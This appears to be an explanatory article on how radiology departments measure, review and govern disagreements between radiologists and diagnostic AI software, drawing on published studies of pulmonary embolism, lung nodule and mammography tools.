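# Governing disagreement between radiologists and AI: second reads, records and institutional oversight

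## What disagreement between a radiologist and AI is, and how it is handled now

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from medical images: X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A radiologist reads an examination by looking through the images, comparing them with any older ones, and writing a report that other doctors act on. Many hospitals now run image-analysis software that vendors sell as artificial intelligence (AI) on the same images. Sometimes the software's output differs from the radiologist's conclusion on the same examination, which is called a disagreement (many papers write "discordance"). Radiologists mostly deal with disagreements informally, by looking again, asking whoever is nearby, or moving on.

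### How AI enters a reading

When a disagreement can arise, and who is there to notice it, depends on when the software runs in the radiologist's workflow. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes the main arrangements. Triage software runs first. It screens each new examination before anyone opens it and moves suspected emergencies, such as bleeding in the brain or a clot in the lungs, up the worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their cases. In one clinical deployment, this cut the average time to a report on CT scans showing lung clots from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. Other tools work during the read, drawing a box or a coloured overlay on a suspicious area, measuring it, or attaching a confidence score.

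Software can also act as a second reader, giving a separate opinion on an examination that a radiologist reads anyway. Breast screening programmes in several countries already have two radiologists read every mammogram (double reading), and researchers have tried two ways of adding AI to this process. In the first, the software reads the images after both radiologists. If neither radiologist would recall the woman but the software flags her images, an arbitrator makes a final review. A prospective study of this arrangement found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. In the second, the software acts as the second reader, and another radiologist reads the images only if the software disagrees with the first. Ng and colleagues simulated this on more than 280,000 mammograms and found that it could remove up to 87% of second human readings.

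The newest tools draft the report, which the radiologist then corrects. In a related arrangement, the radiologist writes the report first. Software then compares the report with what it detected in the images, and raises an alert only if the two differ.

According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *2025 clinical radiology workforce census report*, 58% of UK radiology departments use AI to help interpret images, 26% to prioritise them and 11% to draft reports. The report also found that 41% use it to acquire images, where the software offers no diagnosis for the radiologist to disagree with.

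### Kinds of disagreement

In a hypothetical case, a 64-year-old former smoker has a chest CT for a persistent cough. The hospital runs software that searches for lung nodules, which are small spots, and a few of these turn out to be early cancers.

Suppose the software marks a 7 mm spot in the right upper lobe, and the radiologist looks at it, decides it is a blood vessel seen end-on, and reports no nodule. This is an AI-only finding. It is also an override, because the radiologist saw the output and reported against it. If the radiologist reports a nodule lying against the chest wall and the software has marked nothing there, this is a radiologist-only finding. A count of disagreements should leave out a broken rib that the radiologist notices, because the nodule software does not look for broken ribs.

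The radiologist and the software may also both find a nodule but disagree about its size or location. The software might measure 8 mm and the radiologist 5 mm, or they might mark different spots in the same lobe. Size helps determine whether and when the patient returns for another scan, so a difference in measurement can change the patient's care. A record containing only "nodule: yes" would show this as agreement.

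Finally, the radiologist may never open the AI output, because it arrives after the report has gone out or sits in a separate window from PACS, the system that stores and displays the images. Lynn Antonopoulos (2025), in the daily bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America's annual meeting, described four years of AI use at 20 Swiss imaging centres, where only one in five AI results was available before reporting. When the output goes unopened, nobody has compared the two opinions, and it would be a mistake to count the case as agreement.

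Sometimes the software gives no result to compare with the doctor's. Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, tested software that looks for coronary artery disease in ultrasound scans of the heart. The software rejected 222 of 854 scans for poor image quality. The paper reports 60% agreement with cardiologists, but counts the rejected scans in the total. Among the 625 scans for which both the software and the cardiologists gave a result, agreement was 82%.

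### Accuracy, and why good software can be wrong most of the time

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test does not flag. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a study of 61 readers and 360 prostate MRI examinations. AI assistance raised the readers' sensitivity for significant cancer from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. With or without AI, they caught nearly all significant cancers but also flagged about half of the men who did not have one.

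When a mark appears on the screen, the radiologist wants to know how likely it is to be right. This probability, the positive predictive value, depends heavily on how common the disease is, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 1,000 people have a chest CT, 20 of them have a nodule that matters, and the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. It flags 18 of the 20 and 98 of the other 980, so 18 of the 116 flagged scans are right, or about 16%. If 200 of the 1,000 had such a nodule, the same software would be right in 180 of 260 flagged scans, or 69%. The negative predictive value, the chance that an unflagged scan is clear, is above 99% in the first case, mostly because so few people have such a nodule.

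Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, connect this arithmetic with how radiologists feel about such tools. Where disease is rare, even software with good test results produces mainly false alarms, and its users come to think of it as inaccurate. In their survey of 65 radiologists who had software for detecting bleeding in the brain, only 12 agreed that its false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. A radiologist in that position may well be right to override most AI-only findings, but the habit also leads to overriding the occasional correct alarm.

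The opposite habit is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should prevail. In a mammography reader study covered by the same 2026 review, trainees' accuracy was about 80% when the AI was correct and 20% when it was not. Experts were as susceptible as trainees when the software wrongly downgraded a finding that the reader had got right. Explanations may not help much. In a randomised study, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by roughly 9 to 11 percentage points, even when the software displayed reasons for its output. Automation bias also makes disagreements harder to count, because a case in which the radiologist gives way to a wrong result looks the same as agreement.

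### How many radiologists use AI

There is no single figure for how many radiology departments use AI, largely because the surveys count different things. The firmest figure is for UK departments, since every clinical director answered the census. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* gives it alongside the previous year's. But the census counts a department as a user if it runs one tool on one kind of scan. So do *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed US departments, and *Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands* (van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues, 2023), which followed the early years of adoption there.

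Surveys of individuals are less reliable. For *Radiologists' perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in emergency radiology*, Centini, Fedorov and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2025) sent about 5,000 e-mails and received 57 answers, nine in ten of them from academic hospitals. HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists* (2025) reports a much larger survey by Everlight Radiology, a British company whose radiologists read scans remotely. The review *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* gives the results of a survey by Cè in Lombardy, Italy. Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) surveyed members of the Society of Breast Imaging for *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging*. A group under Azadeh Elmi also surveyed the society's members, and AuntMinnie reports its findings in *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations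 in practice*. The smallest survey, *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, has answers from 21 neuroradiologists.

| Source | Who answered, and when | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal College of Radiologists | All UK radiology departments, 2025 | Department uses AI | 75% (69% in 2024) |
| Wintermark and colleagues | US neuroradiology departments, published 2026 | Department uses AI | 81%, mainly for stroke |
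| van Leeuwen and colleagues | Dutch departments, 2020 and 2022 | Department uses AI | 14 of 43, then 23 of 33 |
| Antonopoulos | Radiologists at 20 Swiss centres, 2021 to June 2025 | Have used AI tools | 91% |
| Nenow and colleagues | 162 breast imaging society members, May 2024 | Use AI-aided detection | 55.6% |
| AuntMinnie | 215 members of the same society | Have implemented AI cancer detection | 47% |
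| HealthExec | 708 radiologists in 50 countries, 2025 | Use AI routinely | 57% do not |
| *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* | 232 radiologists in Lombardy, 2024 | Use AI daily | 36.2% yes, 38.8% no, 25.0% uncertain |
| Centini and colleagues | 57 emergency radiologists worldwide, October 2024 to August 2025 | Frequency of use in emergency imaging | 23% daily, 9% weekly, 30% occasionally, 39% never |
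| *Decoding collaboration obstacles* | 21 neuroradiologists | Use AI-supported programs | 18 of 21 |

Only two of these surveys measured daily use, with results of 23% and 36.2%. The high figures are for departments, or for people who have used a tool at some point. Everlight's results help explain the gap. Staff of the UK's National Health Service (NHS) were well aware that their workplaces had AI, but most did not use it routinely. In the same survey, 67% of radiologists in Australia reported using AI at all, compared with 61% in the UK, 48% in New Zealand and 24% in Ireland.

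Regular use of AI seems to be concentrated in a few tasks. In US neuroradiology, that task is stroke, and in the Swiss network, X-rays of injuries made up 37% of all AI activity. About half of respondents in breast imaging use AI, though both samples consist of people who chose to answer. Daily use still seems unusual in emergency radiology as a whole, but that finding is based on only 57 people.

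### What doctors do when the software disagrees

The easiest response for a radiologist is to look again at the marked spot and then go with their own view. A survey of a national teleradiology practice in the United States by Del Gaizo and colleagues suggests that most disagreements end this way. Of the 65 radiologists, 33 said they trusted the software when it agreed with them, and two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

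The software still affected some of them. Twenty said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and a few mentioned extra consultations caused by the alarms ("I frequently get consults"). Others would have preferred to ignore the output, or had to because it came too late. Four admitted to looking less carefully at scans that the software had marked as negative, though the true number could be higher because this was self-reported.

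Some radiologists also write the disagreement down. One who reads stroke scans complained to the Royal College of Radiologists about losing time because they have to check the AI, often conclude that it is incorrect, and then have to explain this in the report. Explaining the disagreement in the report is the only one of these informal responses that leaves a record for the next doctor.

The most detailed account of what doctors do after disagreeing with AI comes from cardiology. Alongside their test of the heart software, Mahdavi and colleagues asked 61 UK consultant cardiologists what they would do if the AI contradicted their diagnosis of coronary disease, and what they would do if it reported disease they had not found. In both cases, the cardiologists most often said they would order more tests. The second most common answer was to ask a colleague or seek a second opinion, and the third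 was to review the patient's wider records. A small number said they would do nothing further.

The researchers also asked how sure the cardiologists would have to be of their own diagnosis to keep it without pursuing the disagreement further. The average was 69% in the first situation and 65% in the second. Taken literally, these averages mean that a cardiologist who saw about a one-in-three chance of being wrong would not pursue it. Cardiologists with more confidence in AI required more certainty, by almost eight percentage points for each step on a five-point scale, although the effect was statistically significant only where the cardiologist had found disease and the AI had not.

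Much of this may not carry over to radiology. The cardiologists were describing what they would do, without a queue of unread scans waiting. They also look after the patient and can order the next test themselves, whereas a radiologist usually has to recommend it to someone else. Looking again and asking a colleague probably carry over better. Mahdavi and colleagues interpret the answers as a sign of caution rather than automation bias, which seems fair. They add that frequent disagreement could increase testing and costs, and they call for clear guidance on handling it.

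### What informal practice leaves open

Nobody else had to look at the 7 mm spot that the radiologist took for a vessel. A careful radiologist with a chest specialist in the next room might have asked for a second opinion, but one reading alone at night might not have. No rule specified which marks should get a second opinion or whose opinion would count. There was also no time limit for reviewing a mark. If the mark had arrived an hour after the report went out, nobody would have been responsible for opening it, let alone before the patient went home.

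What hospitals record also depends on habit. Becker, Kotter and colleagues (2022), in *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology*, surveyed members of the European Society of Radiology in early 2022. Of 185 who used AI for diagnosis, 82 said they recorded discrepancies with the software and 89 said they did not. Only 64 said the radiology report mentioned the AI. These figures are old, and they probably overstate how common these practices were even then, because only 2.5% of those invited replied and about half of the respondents with AI experience worked in academic institutions, where some of the record-keeping may have been for research.

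To learn from a disagreement, someone also has to find out whether the radiologist or the software was right. Fifty-six of the 185 said they regularly checked the software's accuracy against the final diagnosis in the medical record. Without such a check, if the spot turns out a year later to have been a cancer, the department may not connect it with the mark on the earlier scan. If the spot was a vessel, the department does not find out that its software keeps mistaking vessels for nodules.

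## How often radiologists and AI disagree, and who is right

A department can count its disagreements before it writes rules for handling them. One department did this with software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The software sent alerts to a small window on the radiologists' desktops, and no one was assigned to check that they read them. At least one disagreement went unnoticed for more than two weeks. According to *Implementation of Quality Assurance*, a presentation published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the department ran the software over 912 past scans from a two-month period. Radiologists had missed the clot in 20 of the 103 scans that showed one.

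That exercise covered one kind of error, a clot that the software flags and the radiologist misses. A fuller baseline sorts every scan into four groups, according to whether the software alone, the radiologist alone, both or neither found the disease. The software's answers are easy to export, but the radiologist's answer is usually in the free text of a report. Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, therefore required radiologists to fill in a yes-or-no field for clots in the report template. Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* describes how staff then ran a language-processing program over the reports and checked by hand any report where its answer differed from the field.

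A department without such a field can have a large language model sort the reports. *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring*, a summary by the software vendor Aidoc, describes a test of this on 11,999 scans. Radiologists reviewed every apparent discrepancy, which is necessary because the model can misread a report and record a disagreement that never happened.

Scans that the software did not process should be counted separately. In *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, software that looked for unsuspected clots failed to analyse 21.3% of the general CT scans. Its sensitivity was 65.6% on the scans it analysed and 60.0% on all eligible scans.

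### Five years of disagreements in one hospital system

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) provides one of the most detailed counts. It covers 117,063 scans, all ordered for suspected pulmonary embolism, that 389 radiologists read at eight sites of a US hospital system between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced the AI software at different times between August 2019 and July 2022, so nearly half of the scans predate it. Of the 62,915 later scans, 53,880 have an AI output, and the agreement figures are based on those.

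The software was a triage tool that also showed an orange alert with a heat map over the suspicious area. The typical radiologist had opened the scan before the alert arrived in 99.7% of cases, so the triage rarely mattered and the alert served as a second opinion during the read.

Radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it did not. These are averages across radiologists, so someone who read seven scans counts as much as someone who read a thousand. Across all scans, the rates were 83.7% and 98.2%. The software and the radiologist disagreed on 3.3% of scans. AI-only findings made up 1.7% of scans and radiologist-only findings 1.6%, or roughly 940 and 850 scans. The two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common despite the different agreement rates, because the software left about eight scans unflagged for each one it flagged.

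Radiologists rejected about 30% of flags in the first year after the rollout began and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly stabilised. Disagreement on unflagged scans stayed at 2% to 3% throughout. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three explanations for the fall. Radiologists may have learned from patient outcomes that the flags were usually right, they may have developed automation bias, or the hospital may have given them reasons to go along with the software, such as fear of liability for a missed clot. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require rereading a sample of the flags that radiologists rejected in the first year and of those they accepted later, to see how many showed a real clot.

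Radiologists' rejection rates also varied widely around the average. By year five, the median radiologist rejected none of the flags, while the most sceptical 5% rejected about half or more. Some of this variation is probably noise. The 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read only 300 between them, and half of them read seven or fewer. With about one scan in nine flagged, many would have seen one flag or none, and a radiologist who rejected their only flag would have a rejection rate of 100%. Any comparison of individual radiologists has to account for these small numbers.

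Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of flags and male radiologists 18.0%, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Experience, time of day and number of scans read made no clear difference. Agreement did seem to vary with how closely radiologists looked at the alerts, but not linearly. The software logged whether they moved the cursor over the flagged image. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of flags, while those who did so for 8% and those who did so for 45% both agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group was bypassing the alerts and the 45% group was vetting them. If so, radiologists who ignore the software and those who examine its output most carefully could have the same rejection rate.

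### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 150 of them have a clot. The software has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%, which are the pooled figures Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite from earlier studies of embolism software.

| | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 132 | 119 | 251 |
| Software does not flag it | 18 | 731 | 749 |

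A radiologist who made no mistakes would disagree with this software 137 times, by rejecting its 119 false flags and reporting the 18 clots it missed. A department that treated a low disagreement rate as a sign of quality would rate this radiologist below one who copied every output and made 137 errors.

When most scans are clear, even a radiologist who favors neither result should be expected to accept a larger share of negative results than positive ones. The perfect radiologist in the table's example accepts 98% of unflagged results and 53% of flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take the gap between 84% and 97% to show that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but a gap in this direction would be expected without any such preference. The software in their hospital system must have been more specific than the pooled figure of 86%, because it flagged only 10.7% of scans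 and a specificity of 86% would have produced more false flags than that.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had no expert verdict on the disagreements, so they looked at repeat scans. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI output, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan for a suspected clot within 30 days. When only the radiologist had found a clot on the first scan, both found none on 54% of repeat scans, the radiologist alone found one again on 31%, and both found one on 15%. When only the software had flagged a clot on the first scan, both found none on 65% of repeat scans and both found one on 31%. The radiologist did not reject a software flag on any repeat scan in this second group. The paper's percentages and test statistics imply only 48 patients in the first group and 26 in the second.

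The second scans are weak evidence that the radiologists in the first group were wrong about half the time. A patient whose radiologist reports a clot normally gets blood thinners, so the clot may have gone by the second scan. A clot on the second scan may also be new. The patients who returned were unusual too, since something, perhaps worsening symptoms or a doctor's doubts about the first result, led to another scan so soon. The second reading came from the same software and from radiologists who could look up the first report, so both could repeat an earlier mistake. The 96% of patients who did not return within 30 days have no second reading.

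Thirty-day mortality was 4.3% before the software was introduced and 5.1% afterward. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, although the difference is about five times its standard error. These figures do not show whether the software helped or harmed patients, because the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75% between the two periods and the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic.

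### What expert reviewers found

Specialists at Northwell reviewed the disagreements between radiologists and AI software. Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, a radiologist there, presented the results at the RSNA's 2024 meeting. The results covered 32,501 scans from September 2021 to February 2023, and the radiologists had seen the software's output when they wrote their reports. They disagreed with it on 708 scans (2.18%). The reviewers found the radiologist right in 545 of these and the software right in 163 (23%). When only the software flagged a finding, it was right 37% of the time. Carey reports that the hospital added a correction to the patient's report where necessary.

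The journal version, *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026), has the same number of scans and the same overall agreement, but it gives the software's share of correct verdicts as 11.3%, about half the earlier figure. Among AI-only findings, the share fell from 37% to 14.4%, so about one in seven rejected flags was a real clot, rather than more than one in three. Iversen does not explain the change. The journal figures are probably more reliable for a hospital deciding whether to review rejected flags, but the size of the revision is a reason to treat any such percentage with caution.

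Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, got nearly the opposite result with embolism software from the same vendor, Aidoc. They ran it on scans of 3,316 patients at a Dutch academic hospital, where doctors had written their reports without AI. The software and the reports disagreed on 95 patients, or 2.9%, close to the Northwell rate. The software was right in about 69 of the 95. The doctors had missed 60 clots, and the software had missed 23.

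Most of the clots the doctors missed were in the smallest arterial branches, and only two were in large ones. The trade magazine Respiratory Therapy reports that radiologists and the AI at Northwell also agreed most often on acute clots and on those in the central arteries. Disagreements about embolism are therefore mostly about small clots, which experts also find hardest to agree on.

The timing of the AI output probably explains much of the reversal. A radiologist who sees a correct flag in time can look again and report the clot, and the case then counts as agreement. The remaining disagreements are flags that the radiologist rejected or never opened, and many of the rejected flags were wrong. In the Dutch hospital, nobody had the chance to correct a report, so all of the software's successful catches still counted as disagreements. Software can therefore help a great deal even if few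 of the overridden flags are correct.

Other differences may have contributed. Trainees wrote some of the Dutch reports, and the software seems to have done worse at Northwell, where it missed 15% of confirmed clots, compared with 3% in the Dutch study.

### Why the rates run from 2% to 84%

Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, compared the output of lung nodule software with radiologists' reports for 650 consecutive chest CTs at Massachusetts General Hospital. The two matched completely in 104 cases. The other 546 (84%) had at least one discrepancy.

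The embolism software gives one yes-or-no answer per scan, whereas the nodule software gives the number of nodules and the size and location of each. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues counted a scan as discordant if any of these details differed from the report. They classed 340 scans (52%) as completely discordant because the difference concerned an "actionable" nodule, one large enough to affect the patient's care. In 180 of these (28% of all scans), the software and the report differed on whether the nodule was there. The disagreement rate for the same 650 scans is therefore 84%, 52% or 28%, depending on which differences are counted.

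Even the 52% may be too high for clinical purposes. The paper generally sets the threshold for an actionable solid nodule at 6 mm, but its examples of complete discordance include missed nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm. To count only differences that would change a patient's follow-up, a department has to apply its threshold strictly.

Measured accuracy also depends on whether results are counted by examination, image or fracture. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) tested software on X-rays of 48 children with brittle bone disease and scored the same output in all three ways. By examination, the software only had to flag something in an examination that contained a fracture, and its accuracy was 75%. By image, its accuracy was 82%. By fracture, its box had to overlap the real fracture by at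 least 40%, and its accuracy was 65%. The software missed 80 of 206 fractures but only 9 of the 65 examinations that contained a fracture, because many children had several. The count by examination may be enough for deciding whether a child has any fracture, but like a record that contains only "nodule: yes", it doesn't show whether the software marked the right place.

| Source | Task | Had the radiologist access to the AI output? | Disagreement | Who decided | Software right |
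|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues | Clot, yes or no | Yes | 3.3% | Nobody | Unknown |
| Carey | Clot, yes or no | Yes | 2.2% | Expert radiologists | 23% |
| Iversen | Same scans as Carey | Yes | 2.2% | Thoracic radiologists | 11.3% |
| Langius-Wiffen and colleagues | Clot, yes or no | No | 2.9% | Two readers, and a third if they differed | About 73% |
| Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues | Nodules: presence, number, size, type and place | Yes | 84% | One thoracic radiologist | At most 2 of 546 cases |

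### Choosing a reference standard

The last two columns of the table depend on each study's reference standard, which is its method for deciding what a scan really shows. In the nodule study, the standard was the judgement of one experienced chest radiologist, who upheld the original report in all but two of the 546 cases. This high rate of agreement may be partly an artefact of the study design. The reviewer saw both the report and the AI output, and knew which was which. He also had to decide matters such as whether a nodule measured 5 mm or 8 mm, without a biopsy or later scan to confirm the answer. The software may well have performed badly, but this design could not show clearly how badly.

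Langius-Wiffen and colleagues used two independent reviewers and brought in a third when they differed. This protects against one reviewer's quirks, though all three could see the report and the AI output. A department can easily improve on both designs by removing the labels, so that the reviewer sees two conclusions without knowing which came from the software.

Excluding doubtful cases is a less attractive shortcut. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, three senior radiologists discussed each discrepancy and dropped any scan on which they could not confidently agree. This gives a clean measure of performance on clear cases, but a baseline for a disagreement protocol should include the doubtful scans, because the protocol has to handle them. The baseline should also allow "the experts could not tell" as a verdict.

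In breast imaging, researchers can often check who was right, because a biopsy shows whether a suspicious area was cancer. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, had 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms. Biopsies confirmed the cancers, and most of the other women had gone 24 months without a cancer diagnosis. When the software and a radiologist disagreed, the software was right more often against junior residents (560 of 838 readings, or 67%) than against consultants (174 of 319, or 55%).

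Half of the women in the Singapore study had cancer, so these percentages would not hold in a screening programme, where cancer is rare. Biopsy and follow-up are also slow, so a department that waits two years for its reference standard will be judging a version of the software it may no longer use.

Reviewing only disagreements also leaves out the scans on which both sides were wrong. In the 1,000-scan example, suppose the radiologist also overlooks 6 of the 18 clots that the software misses. No reviewer looks at those 6 patients' scans, because both sides found nothing. Iversen quotes a sensitivity of 99.2% for Northwell's radiologists working with the software, but that figure leaves out any clot that both missed, because the reviewers examined only the disagreements. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their study. It does not affect their comparison of the two sides,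 but it may make both look more sensitive than they are.

The remedy is to reread some scans whether or not the radiologist and the AI disagreed. The protocol *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification* describes a plan to do this for embolism, in which three heart and chest radiologists read four months of consecutive scans without at first seeing the original report or the AI output. Few departments could spare that much specialist time, but they could start by rereading a random sample of the scans on which both the radiologist and the AI found nothing.

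Only a fairly large sample of rereads can show that shared misses are rare. If a reviewer rereads 300 scans on which the radiologist and the AI both found no clot, and finds none either, the true rate of shared misses could still plausibly be as high as 1%. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, both found no clot on about 47,000 scans, so a 1% rate would mean about 470 missed clots.

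## Choosing which disagreements get a second look

A department that has counted its disagreements still needs a trigger, a rule that selects which ones someone should review. A trigger should specify the finding, the direction of the disagreement, any minimum size or score, whether it matters that the radiologist opened the AI output, and how soon the review must happen. For the lung nodule software in the earlier example, the trigger might require a second radiologist to review, within one working day, any solid nodule of 6 mm or more that the software marks but that is missing from the signed report. Under that rule, a second radiologist would have looked at the 7 mm spot that the first radiologist took for a vessel.

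### Which disagreements to include

Reviewing every disagreement is the easiest rule to write, and it may be practical for software with a yes-or-no output. The hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied had about 1,790 disagreements over lung clots in five years, or roughly one a day across eight sites. With nodule software, the same rule would have sent 546 of the 650 scans at Massachusetts General Hospital to review, more than a third of them for differences not involving an actionable nodule.

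Many triggers for a second look apply only when the AI detects something the radiologist did not report. The argument is that unreported disease goes untreated, whereas a finding the radiologist reports usually leads to more tests or to a doctor who can question it. But these AI-only findings can be very numerous. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, ran software on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. The software looked for seven findings, including nodules, collapsed lungs and broken ribs, and compared its results with the signed reports. In 5,289 cases (21.1%), it detected something that it could not find in the report. A radiologist employed by the software's vendor, Oxipit, reviewed all of these and kept 47, of which the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35.

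The vendor's radiologist reviewed about 151 cases for each confirmed miss, but spent an average of only three seconds on each case. All the reviews together took less than five hours, or under nine minutes per confirmed miss. Three seconds may be enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm. However, the hospitals' radiologists saw only the 47 cases that the vendor's radiologist selected, so the study does not show how many real misses were among the 5,242 dismissed.

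Setting a minimum size for flagged findings can sharply reduce the number of reviews. Topff and colleagues cite a study by Cavallo and colleagues in which software checked emergency CT scans for unreported nodules larger than 6 mm. It flagged 50 of 19,246 scans, and 34 of the reports received an addendum, a formal addition to a signed report.

Similarly, raising the minimum AI score for a second look reduces the number of reviews but also excludes any real misses with lower scores. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of disease, so a department should choose the threshold from its own data. It can sort the AI-only findings from its baseline count by score and check how many real misses each threshold would have caught.

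Another option is to review only disagreements about dangerous conditions. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the teleradiology company Virtual Radiologic (vRad) used malpractice cases and its own data to identify the conditions costliest to miss: bleeding in the brain, pulmonary embolism, a tear in the aorta, an abscess around the spinal cord and a blocked artery to the gut. In Radiology Business, vRad's chief medical officer describes a system that now covers six conditions. When the AI detects one that the report doesn't mention, the system sends the scan to a quality committee, which can correct the report and notify the care team.

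The share of flags that reviewers confirm also varies greatly by condition. In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, two lead radiologists at an NHS trust checked findings that software had flagged but the original reports did not mention. They confirmed 46.0% of the flags for emphysema, 43.2% for a widened aorta, 11.5% for pulmonary embolism, 9.2% for lung nodules and 5.6% for rib fractures. It makes sense to accept a lower confirmation rate where a delay is dangerous, because a department that went by these percentages alone would review emphysema, a chronic lung disease, before embolism, which can kill within hours.

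Whichever of these rules a department chooses, it should also give a second read to a random sample of scans on which the radiologist and the software agreed.

### Cross-Check QA

A department can also limit review to AI outputs that the radiologist never opened. Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood (2023), in *Cross-Check QA*, describe an early system of this kind. Their health system ran Aidoc's software on emergency and other high-acuity CT scans to look for bleeding in the brain, fractures of the neck and pulmonary embolism. After the radiologist reported a scan, language-processing software read the report to see whether it was negative. The system selected a scan for review if it met three criteria:

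1. The radiologist's report was negative.
2. The AI gave a high probability that the finding was present.
3. The radiologist had not viewed the AI output.

The system automatically e-mailed the quality team only if a scan met all three criteria. The team then arranged a second review. If the review confirmed a missed diagnosis, staff added an addendum to the report and documented that they had communicated the change. Health Imaging's *Natural language processing can limit report discrepancies between AI and radiologists* presents disagreement and non-use of the software as alternative criteria, which would make the trigger much broader.

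Between March 2020 and September 2022, the software processed 111,674 scans and marked 12,412 as positive. According to *Cross-Check QA*, 46 scans met the criteria and 26 of them showed a missed diagnosis. The 46 were 0.04% of all scans and 0.4% of the AI-positive ones, so applying the 0.04% figure to AI-positive scans would understate the rate about tenfold.

This trigger is efficient, at 1.8 reviews for each miss. It is also likely to cause little resentment, because it does not question decisions radiologists made after seeing the AI output. But this is also its main weakness. A radiologist who opens the output, looks at a correct mark for two seconds and rejects it has met the system's standard, so the 7 mm spot would never have reached the quality team. The 46 cases therefore show how often radiologists issued a negative report without opening a positive output, but not how many correct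 flags they saw and overrode.

### Reviewing mammograms that the radiologist cleared

A newer programme does review overrides in US breast screening, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. RadNet, a company with imaging centres in several states, uses DeepHealth software that gives the radiologist a suspicion level and marks suspicious areas during the read. If the software's score is above a set threshold and the radiologist still does not recall the woman, the system sends the images to a breast imaging specialist. If the specialist also finds them suspicious, the two discuss them and the first radiologist makes the final decision.

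Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, compared 208,891 examinations under this programme with 370,692 from the same practices before it began. Specialists reviewed 16,763 examinations (8.0%) over the five months of data. That is about 111 a day, or one per site per day. The cancer detection rate rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000 examinations, and the recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. This amounts to about 207 more cancers detected and 1,250 more recalls than the earlier rates would have produced in the same number of women, or about six additional recalls for each additional cancer detected.

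Louis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the second review from that of the software's marks. The marks were introduced at the same time and may have led the first radiologist to recall more women with cancer. Even if the specialists' reviews accounted for the entire increase, it took about 81 reviews to find each additional cancer. The study also compared two periods rather than randomised groups, and it had too little follow-up to count cancers that the programme missed.

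The researchers also claim that the programme provides nearly the full benefit of double reading for less than 10% of the added effort. They base this on a comparison between their own 21.6% increase in detection and a 2004 estimate that double reading increases detection by 11%. But the 21.6% includes the effect of the AI marks, so it is weak evidence of how selective review compares with having a second radiologist read every mammogram.

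The study had no external funding. Seven of its nine authors were employees or shareholders of DeepHealth, and the other two consulted for it. The company also controls the data and code. These ties don't make the results wrong, but an independent replication would be valuable.

The study avoids the self-selection problem in an earlier evaluation. An RSNA press release describes that version of the programme, which women could choose to join and 36% did. Their recalls were 15% more likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis, but women who choose an enhanced review may differ in their risk of cancer. In the later study, all patients received the AI option at no additional charge, according to Radiology Business' *RadNet touts results from largest real-world analysis of AI-powered breast cancer screening*.

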